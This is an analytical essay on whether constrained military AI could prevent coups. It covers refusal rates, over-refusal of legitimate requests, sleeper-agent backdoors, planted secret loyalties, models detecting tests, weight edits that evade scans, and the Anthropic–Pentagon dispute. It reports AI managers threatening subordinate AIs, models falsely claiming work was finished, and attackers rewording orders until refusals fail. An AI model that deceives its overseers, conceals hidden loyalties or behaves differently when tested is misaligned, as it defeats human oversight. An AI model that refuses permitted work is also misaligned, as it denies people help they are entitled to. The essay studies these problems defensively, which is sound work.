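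Soldiers have an advantage over drones in detecting false reports. A private outside parliament can see that nobody is shooting, recognise the speaker from television and phone a relative. A drone may have only the information headquarters sends it. Engineers could give it its own cameras and a direct line to the legislature. A simpler protection is a rule that applies whatever the facts are, such as never stopping legislators from entering their chamber. No false report could justify an exception, and in a real attack human police could keep the legislators away.

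### Laws that permit tyranny

A rule that machines must refuse unlawful orders has to keep working when the law changes. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. Stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. A law-following machine might have refused to help the stormtroopers threaten deputies before the act passed, but afterwards it would have had legal grounds to enforce the cabinet's decrees.

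Current models tend to follow the letter of a rule over its spirit. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests, often while discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience.

Respecting every official rule would have been dangerous in Seoul. Yoon's martial law decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and lawmakers had to get past a police blockade to vote it down. An assistant with this habit might have refused to help them reach the chamber while still doing routine work for the president's staff.

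Other tests suggest that refusals can favour people in power, so a country that deployed a thoroughly constrained AI could find that it mainly restrained the opposition. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that ten models refused 34 per cent of requests for material criticising governments and leaders in restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent for permissive ones. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. The models were especially reluctant to help people organise, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government.

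A companion post to *Blind Refusal* concludes that models need "real moral character" as well as obedience to rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that some moral training is probably desirable but warn against relying on it heavily. Democratic legislatures make the law and courts interpret it, whereas a company's choice of values invites accusations of political bias. They cite the backlash after Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

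Their caution seems right for armed machines. A general who overthrows a government usually claims to be following his conscience, and machines that acted on their own moral views could be just as dangerous. A narrower remedy is a short list of things that machines must never do, even if a later law allows them, such as preventing an election or closing a legislature. The list would have covered the worst parts of 1933 and still left ordinary policy to elected governments. It would also give great power to whoever could write or amend it.

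### Commanders who want obedient weapons

Many armed forces would rather have no such list, because they want weapons to do whatever the commander orders. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark for military AI, counts refusal as a failure. The models it tested seldom refused, and the highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7 per cent of questions. But the refusals tended to be on critical questions, such as when troops may open fire or how to treat detainees. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) recommends training closed military models until they never refuse.

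The complaint behind this is reasonable. A soldier who asks how the rules of engagement apply to a prisoner is trying to obey the law, and a model that won't answer makes a violation more likely. Hall also describes a democratic objection, that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable, and quotes Hegseth's charge that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

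An army that wants machines that never refuse orders wants more obedience than it may demand from soldiers. American soldiers, for example, must refuse patently illegal orders. A commander who intends to stay within the law loses little if his machines do the same, as long as they rarely make mistakes.

That condition is hard to meet for a whole army. Suppose an automated force receives a million orders a year, of which one is unlawful, and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand. It will wrongly refuse about 1,000 orders a year, and commanders would soon demand a way to turn the constraint off. If the constraint covers only armed operations at home, and there are a thousand of those a year, the force will wrongly refuse about one. Independent key-holders could review that refusal and overrule it. A narrow constraint is therefore more likely to stay in place than a broad one, though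 it would stop fewer kinds of abuse.

In an automated force, many orders would come from other machines. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user was an AI agent, the models' odds of refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled. The models would thus be more likely to refuse an AI staff officer than a human one, although an AI working for the people seizing power could pretend to be human.

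Machines may also put pressure on each other. *coercion and deception in ai to ai management* describes a test in which a subordinate AI refused to complete a task for its AI manager. Anthropic's models did not threaten the subordinate, but every other company's models did. Grok and Gemini also lied that the work was finished, and a lie like that could mislead humans trying to stop a coup. The test shows that removing human officers need not remove bullying from a chain of command, though it measured how the manager behaved and not whether threats work on a subordinate.

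### When every copy makes the same mistake

The claim that every copy refuses alike has an unwelcome counterpart. If one copy obeys an unlawful order, the others probably will too.

Suppose a coup plotter needs three of five brigades to succeed. If the brigades are human and decide independently, some may refuse while others obey. If all five consist of copies of one model that receive the same order and information, they will either all obey or all refuse.

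| Chance that any one brigade obeys | Plotter's chance with five independent human brigades | Plotter's chance with five brigades of identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |

Having brigades that decide independently protects a country when each brigade is more likely to refuse an unlawful order than obey it. If each human brigade has a 30 per cent chance of obeying, identical machines are safer only if their chance is below about 16 per cent. Where brigades are more likely to obey than refuse, identical machines are safer even if they are no more reliable. A country with a loyal military culture therefore has more to lose from identical machines than one that already fears its army.

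Human brigades are not really independent, because each one watches the others. When soldiers lean towards refusing, the true risk from them is therefore higher than the table shows. Machines would not follow one another in this way.

But a coup plotter may get several attempts at a machine. If each version of his order has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the constraint, ten versions give him about a 40 per cent chance that at least one works, and that version will then work on every copy. With a private copy of the model, he could find it before the coup begins. Liu and colleagues report that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get round, so a high refusal rate on ordinary requests gives little assurance against someone who keeps trying.

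A leader who wants machines to carry out unlawful orders may not need to word those orders cleverly. Whoever runs a language model, which in an army would be headquarters, can give it standing instructions that apply to all its work. *AuAu* (2026), which measured authoritarian tendencies in 17 models, found that one simple authoritarian standing instruction greatly strengthened those tendencies, and only two models proved robust. The experiment measured opinions and responses to ordinary tasks, not obedience to military orders. Still, headquarters could send such an instruction to a whole fleet as quickly as it could brief one colonel.

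Uniformity also makes repairs easier. If testers find an unlawful order that the model accepts, engineers can correct every copy, whereas no army can retrain all its soldiers overnight. Copies in different places may also respond differently to the same order because they receive different information. A drone whose camera shows legislators walking calmly into parliament might refuse an order that another copy accepts in a dark street two miles away. This helps only if the machines can act on their own sensor data when it contradicts headquarters.

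Putting AI from two companies in each robot helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. The five models Hall tested came from five companies in two countries and responded very differently to direct requests, but nearly all carried out nearly all of the disguised programming jobs. A plotter who split his order into innocent-looking parts might therefore get past both models in the same robot.

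## Whether anyone can check what a military AI is loyal to

The case for constrained AI depends on being able to inspect it. Engineers can copy a model, question it as often as they like and read all its parameters, whereas nobody can directly examine an officer's thoughts. If they could determine from this whom the model would serve in a coup, a government would have better evidence about its machines' loyalty than it has ever had about its officers'.

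Inspectors can learn very little about a military AI's loyalties by examining only its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares the task with arms control. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell the two apart. A model's weights provide no comparable signal, and an engineer can't see from them whether the model will carry out a launch order that its makers told it to refuse. Auditors have to infer this from the model's answers, its internal activity or its training data. To test how well auditors do this, researchers plant hidden dispositions in models and then try to find them.

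### Loyalties, triggers and accidents

A hidden loyalty, one of the three coup risks that Forethought identified, is deliberate and concealed. Researchers usually call it a "secret loyalty" and call the person or group it favours the "principal".

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, secret loyalties vary in when they become active and in what the model then does. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action when given a password, while a model with a broad one would look for opportunities in everything it did and choose for itself how to help whoever it is secretly loyal to.

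The narrowest case is an ordinary backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker chooses both the trigger and the resulting behavior in advance. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack. A plotter could paint that marking on his own trucks, but the backdoor would do nothing else for him. A drone that was broadly loyal to him might also report a false engine fault when ordered to defend parliament, even if nobody had planned for that order.

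Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf, but that models may gain both soon. An attacker might use much the same method to plant a backdoor or a broad loyalty, and which one resulted would depend on how capable the model was. The same tampering could therefore have worse effects in a later model.

A model with unintended misalignment pursues goals that nobody chose for it, so it has no principal. A hidden loyalty, by contrast, favours someone in particular, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can use this. Auditors can give a model the same situation with different names in it and look for unequal treatment.

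It can be hard to tell whether an AI's loyalty to someone is accidental or was planted deliberately. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and said it happened because the model had information about who made it. An army that found its drones deferring to a contractor would have to fix them in either case, but it would also need to know whether someone had planted the loyalty, because that person might have planted others.

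### Sleeper agents and what followed

The best-known experiment on planted deception is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote normal code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings and even adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and correct the responses. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it only appeared safer.

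These models had fixed triggers rather than loyalties. Because the researchers planted the triggers themselves, the experiment does not measure how often real models contain them. But it suggests that an army that suspects a model may not be able to fix it by retraining, the obvious remedy.

Detection soon looked more promising than removal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites later work in which simple probes, which are small statistical tests of a model's internal activity, detected sleeper agents like Hubinger's. Nobody yet knows whether probes would also catch a model trained to evade them.

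Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a new way to plant a backdoor. Editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons made it run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, but the model otherwise behaved normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. The technique requires access to the stored weights, which some of the custodians in an automated force would have.

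Banerjee and Aarne ranked direct changes to weights as a lesser threat because they expected such edits to leave clear traces. Microsoft's researchers partly agree, since advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look. But reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, and one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had published no detection or false-alarm rates. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

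### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective planted in a model without being told what it was. They trained the model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The model learned to exploit these flaws instead of giving users what they wanted, and further training taught it to conceal this.

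Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. The Foundation for American Innovation says that success required access to the model's weights and training data, and that the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors, like that team, can only question a model.

The result is encouraging for a government that can insist on full access, but the teams had an important advantage over real auditors because they knew there was something to find. The objective also didn't serve any person or group, so the game didn't test whether auditors can find a loyalty.

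### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

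With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest type, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

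Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped the investigator on some of the easier models but made it slightly worse on the hardest ones. That seems to conflict with the 2025 game, in which the winners were those with access to the model's weights and training data. One explanation is that the investigator misread or ignored useful evidence from the tools. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

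One of the 14 behaviours is especially relevant to coups because it depended on who was speaking. The model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model. An auditor might detect loyalty to a particular general in the same way, but only if they thought to check what the model writes for the user.

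### A planted loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The loyalty was supposed to appear only with users who already held extreme views that would help him. It appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

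They then audited the models by conversation alone, using five methods and giving the auditor different amounts of information:

- An auditor who knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty never found it.
- An auditor who also knew the circumstances in which it would appear, but not whom it favoured, never found it either.
- An auditor who knew which politician to suspect found it in at most 17 per cent of the model's answers, and with most methods in far fewer.

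Investigators who fear a self-coup have an advantage over most auditors because they know whom to suspect. Their suspects might include the president, the defence minister, the heads of a few suppliers and some foreign governments. They can also question the AI repeatedly. If each answer has a one in ten chance of revealing the loyalty, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 30 answers will reveal it.

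Auditors who draw out an answer that reveals a planted loyalty may still not recognise it. Lamerton and Roger knew what loyalty they had planted, and they checked suspicious answers by hand. When an automated auditor set up the right circumstances with the right politician, their smallest model showed the loyalty in 40 per cent of conversations. The same model without the planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 conversations, but auditors who had no copy without the planted loyalty for comparison could easily have accused the wrong model.

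Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal in every plausible situation. With ten principals, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that comes to 20,000 conversations, and the list of situations might still omit the right one.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate a sample of 100 for concern. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most worrying were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, it gave three conversations the top rating, one of which was planted. Finding one planted example is enough to start an investigation. But this check needs complete and honest records of the training data, which a disloyal custodian might be able to falsify. Lamerton and Roger also expect more sophisticated attackers to use data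 that looks innocent.

The experiment's results are also partly reassuring for defenders. Planting this loyalty took about 60,000 training examples, compared with fewer than 1,000 for an ordinary backdoor, and the loyalty still failed to appear in almost a third of the conversations meant to trigger it. A plotter would want a more reliable loyalty, but making it active in a wider range of situations would give auditors more chances to see it.

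### Models that recognise a test

All of these audits depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in service. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random pair of transcripts, one of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would pick out the test about 89 per cent of the time and the worst about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

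Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted. They treat the scores as a rough ceiling on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal activity connected with recognising tests changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

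This weakens the reassurance a government could get from 3,000 staged coups. A model loyal to the president could refuse all 3,000 staged orders and obey the real one, if it could tell them apart.

It may be harder for a model to distinguish a real coup from a staged one than a benchmark from a chat. Suppose a model meets 3,000 staged coups for every real one, then sees evidence ten times as likely in a real coup as in a staged one. The odds are still about 300 to one that the coup is staged. A model that acted only when the odds strongly favored a real coup would probably miss it, so frequent and realistic exercises would make a hidden loyalty less useful to a plotter. The plotter could get around this by giving the machines a secret signal. Auditors who don't know the signal can't include it in their exercises, so even a crude trigger can survive a lot of testing.

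### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that it would have caught a disloyal model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that the audit never flags a model without one. The table shows the chance that the model has a hidden loyalty despite a clean result. It uses two detection rates from Sheshadri and colleagues as examples, the average on their hardest models (22 per cent) and their best tool's overall rate (58 per cent).

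| Share of hidden loyalties the audit finds | Chance of a hidden loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 22% | 0.78% |
| 58% | 0.42% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

The gains in the two middle rows are modest for the amount of work involved. Repeating the audit with the same tools would add less than it would if the tests were independent, because a tool that misses a loyalty once is likely to miss it again.

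False alarms make matters worse. If ten of 1,000 models had hidden loyalties, an audit that detected 58 per cent of such models would catch about six. If it also wrongly flagged one in 20 of the others, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Commanders who had lost several good models to false alarms would soon take new alarms less seriously.

These rates also come from tests on loyalties and other behaviours that researchers planted. A plotter could test his own model with the published audit tools and adjust it until it passed them all, which would lower the real detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour added through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. But auditing tools are improving, and a government could spend far more examining one military model than these researchers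 spent on each of theirs.

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that auditing should be only one of several defences. They would also secure the computers used to train models, check the data, and monitor models in service on the assumption that some secret loyalties will go undetected. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor as well. It recommends that governments buy evaluation tools from a different supplier than the systems being evaluated, much as buying weapons from several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do.

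### Vetting officers and vetting models

Armies have never had proof of an officer's loyalty either. They rely on his record, what his colleagues say about him and how he has behaved under pressure, all of which can mislead. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. In Chile, General Prats misjudged Pinochet despite having worked with him.

Auditors of AI have some advantages over people who vet officers. They can test a model in simulated coups, and when a better test is developed, they can run it on the same, unchanged model. They can also measure how often they fail by planting loyalties in models and counting how many they miss, whereas armies don't plant known traitors among their officers to test their screeners.

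People have known an officer for decades. His classmates have seen him drunk, passed over for promotion and angry at politicians. To fool them about his loyalty, he would have had to pretend all that time, including years when he had no reason to. A new military AI model may have existed for only a few months, and most of what anyone knows about it comes from tests.

A mistake in auditing a model is more dangerous than a mistake in vetting an officer. Suppose an army has 1,000 officers and its vetting lets through ten who would join a coup. A plotter still has to find those ten without alerting the rest, so vetting can be quite unreliable and still protect the country. Someone who has planted a hidden loyalty in a model doesn't have to approach anyone, because he knows where the loyalty is and every copy has it. An audit of a model therefore has to be far more reliable than the vetting of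 any one officer to give the same protection. Judging by the evidence from 2025 and 2026, no audit is nearly that reliable.

Who commissions the audit matters as much as its quality. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that every institution now in a position to check advanced models for the American government belongs to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalties to China or to an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. They also have power over the companies through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases. The foundation says past administrations have used such power over private companies, and gives the example of Biden White House officials who pressed social media platforms during the pandemic to remove posts the administration considered misinformation. Two courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion,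 but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The foundation adds that an AI company might learn to anticipate what its evaluator would like without being pressed.

It proposes that Congress create its own evaluator, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to the legislature. The 2025 game suggests that such an evaluator would need the weights and training data of military models, and the executive branch could resist handing these over on grounds of secrecy. The Senate's power to confirm American generals is a precedent for sharing the job, but the Senate has no such vote on the models that might one day replace the generals' soldiers.

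## Who may change the constraints

Governments will sometimes need to change the rules that a military AI follows. Legislatures pass new laws, enemies learn to exploit a fixed rule, and engineers discover that they wrote one badly. Somebody must therefore have lawful authority to make changes, quite apart from any custodian who might make them illicitly. This creates a dilemma:

- If elected officials can alter the safeguards, an official attempting a self-coup can alter them too, perhaps without breaking any law until the machines already obey him.
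- If elected officials can't alter the safeguards, then engineers, judges or a company hold a veto over lawful government. That also breaches civilian control.

Democracies already have a few limits that no current majority can remove. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, and unelected judges enforce the ban. Few people object that this takes power from elected government, because elected representatives adopted the limit openly. A company that writes a similar limit into a sales contract has a much weaker claim to be obeyed, and an engineer who secretly trains one into a model has no claim.

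### Slower and wider decisions

A mandatory delay is the simplest way to let elected officials change the safeguards without letting any one of them do so overnight. An American president who loses an election has between 73 and 79 days left in office. If every loosening of the constraints took 90 days to come into force, none that he started after his defeat would take effect in time to help him stay. He would have to start before the vote, when his opponents could campaign on it.

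Delay does more harm in wartime. Suppose an enemy finds a new way to exploit a constraint every six months, and each correction takes 90 days to take effect. The force would fight with a known weakness about half the time. Delaying only changes to rules about using force at home would avoid most of this harm, but not during an invasion. In February 2022, Russian troops landed at an airfield on the edge of Kyiv on the first day of their attack. A rule that kept armed drones out of the government quarter could have hampered the defence, and Ukraine could not have waited 90 days to lift it.

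Requiring a legislative supermajority to change the constraints restrains a president even if his own party does whatever he asks. If his party holds 220 of 400 seats and a change needs two-thirds, or 267 votes, he has to persuade 47 opponents. But if the rule requires only two-thirds of the members present, he can lock out 70 opponents, and his 220 supporters will make up exactly two-thirds of the remaining 330. Counting against all 400 seats prevents this, but if an enemy attack killed or cut off 100 members, nearly nine in ten of the rest would have to agree. Even without such losses, 134 members could block a change that the army badly needed. Germany's constitution deals with part of this problem by letting a committee of 48 act for parliament if it can't meet during an armed attack, though the committee may not amend the constitution.

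A change can also require the consent of several parties, such as the president, the opposition leaders and a court. Each could then withhold consent to win an unrelated concession, as American legislators do when the government's funding is about to expire. An enemy could freeze the rules by putting any one of them out of action. Commanders also tend to press for an end to such arrangements, as they did with civilian custody of American nuclear weapons.

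Another possibility is to let changes take effect only after an election. The American constitution already treats changes to Congress's pay this way, so that members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. Under such a rule, a president who loosened a safeguard could not be sure of benefiting from the change. In the United States the wait could last up to two years if the rule referred to congressional elections. It could last much longer in countries that suspend elections in wartime. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and martial law prevented Ukraine from holding the presidential election due in 2024. A president who refused to accept defeat would also bring back the problem of rival claimants.

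Finland's constitutional amendments normally have to wait for an election, but parliament can declare one urgent by a five-sixths vote and then pass it at once by two-thirds. Parliament could probably reach five-sixths during a real attack, but probably not for a president who invented a bomb threat. For rules about armed force at home, a long delay that such a vote can waive looks better than a delay or a supermajority requirement alone, although the waiver fails if parliament can't meet.

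### A dispute over two contract terms

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over two constraints that no legislature had written. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

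Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

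Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed use for all lawful purposes. By the company's account, the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and ruled out directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI would also run its own safety software, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff, according to a press report that Judge Lin cites. The limit on autonomous weapons seems weak where it depends on Pentagon policy, because the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. OpenAI replied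 that the contract refers to the rules in force at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI published only parts of the contract.

### What each side argued

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of their armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, put it more carefully. He argued that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is the ordinary principle of civilian control. Most people would see a breach of it if a general attached his own conditions to lawful orders, even though the Senate confirms generals and doesn't confirm company executives.

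The government also had practical objections. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of a battle can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also warned that an AI model is a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. His worry is fair, because auditors do badly at finding planted loyalties. In their court filings, government lawyers pointed to a 2025 episode in which an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

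The government also considered the two limits unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, he also said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and Congress can tighten them if it finds them too loose.

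Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons on engineering grounds, because Anthropic did not believe Claude was reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. An aircraft manufacturer likewise sets a maximum speed without trying to command the air force that flies the aircraft.

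Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law is out of date. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A program that combined millions of legally available records might reveal more about a person than any legislator had imagined, and it could still be lawful. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a seller has much less power than a veto would give it when its customer can go elsewhere.

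The government has the better argument about who should have the final word, especially on surveillance, where Anthropic was judging policy more than its own product. But "any lawful use" doesn't settle who decides what is lawful, and within the executive branch the president and the lawyers he appoints make that decision. This arrangement is tolerable for most military operations, but it is a poor safeguard against a self-coup because the president would be judging the legality of his own actions.

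Anthropic's limits would have done little to stop a self-coup anyway. They were only written terms, and Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon also had another supplier by the end of the day.

### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin first blocked the government's actions temporarily in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted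 that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a designation under the other law, which covers supply-chain risks in federal purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Extracts from its order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) show how reluctant the judges were to overrule the military in wartime. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk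 Label*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think that a contractor who honestly and openly enforces its restrictions poses the kind of risk the law describes, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

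The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon already has, while Judge Katsas was concerned with how Anthropic might design one. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (petition summarised in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the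 full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If Judge Katsas's reasoning stands, it could also apply to law-following AI. Suppose a supplier trained its model to refuse any order to close a legislature. The Pentagon could say that this might block an operation it considered lawful, and the supplier's good intentions would be no defence. The supplier would be much safer if Congress had required the refusal.

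The dispute also shows that courts act more slowly than a coup can unfold. Judge Lin's temporary order came within weeks, which is fast for a court, but South Korea's martial law lasted only a few hours.

### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were still open, Trump signed the memorandum on military and intelligence AI known as NSPM-11. It says no company may be able to disable, alter or "prevent use of" a system the military depends on. It also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible, since a contractual ban on certain uses is arguably a way of preventing them. An agency head can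 make an exception for up to a year and must report it to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, from 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. In his order for the update, Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but he didn't mention human judgement.

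The two phrases protect against different dangers. A rule about human judgement limits what machines may do by themselves, whoever is in charge of them, while a rule about the chain of command determines whose orders they follow. The chain-of-command rule would help against a rogue colonel but not against the president, who is at the top of the chain. The memorandum's definition of the chain of command refers to a "lawful objective", so a designer could argue that an order to close Congress falls outside it. But nobody outside the executive branch helps decide which objectives are lawful, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, complains that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

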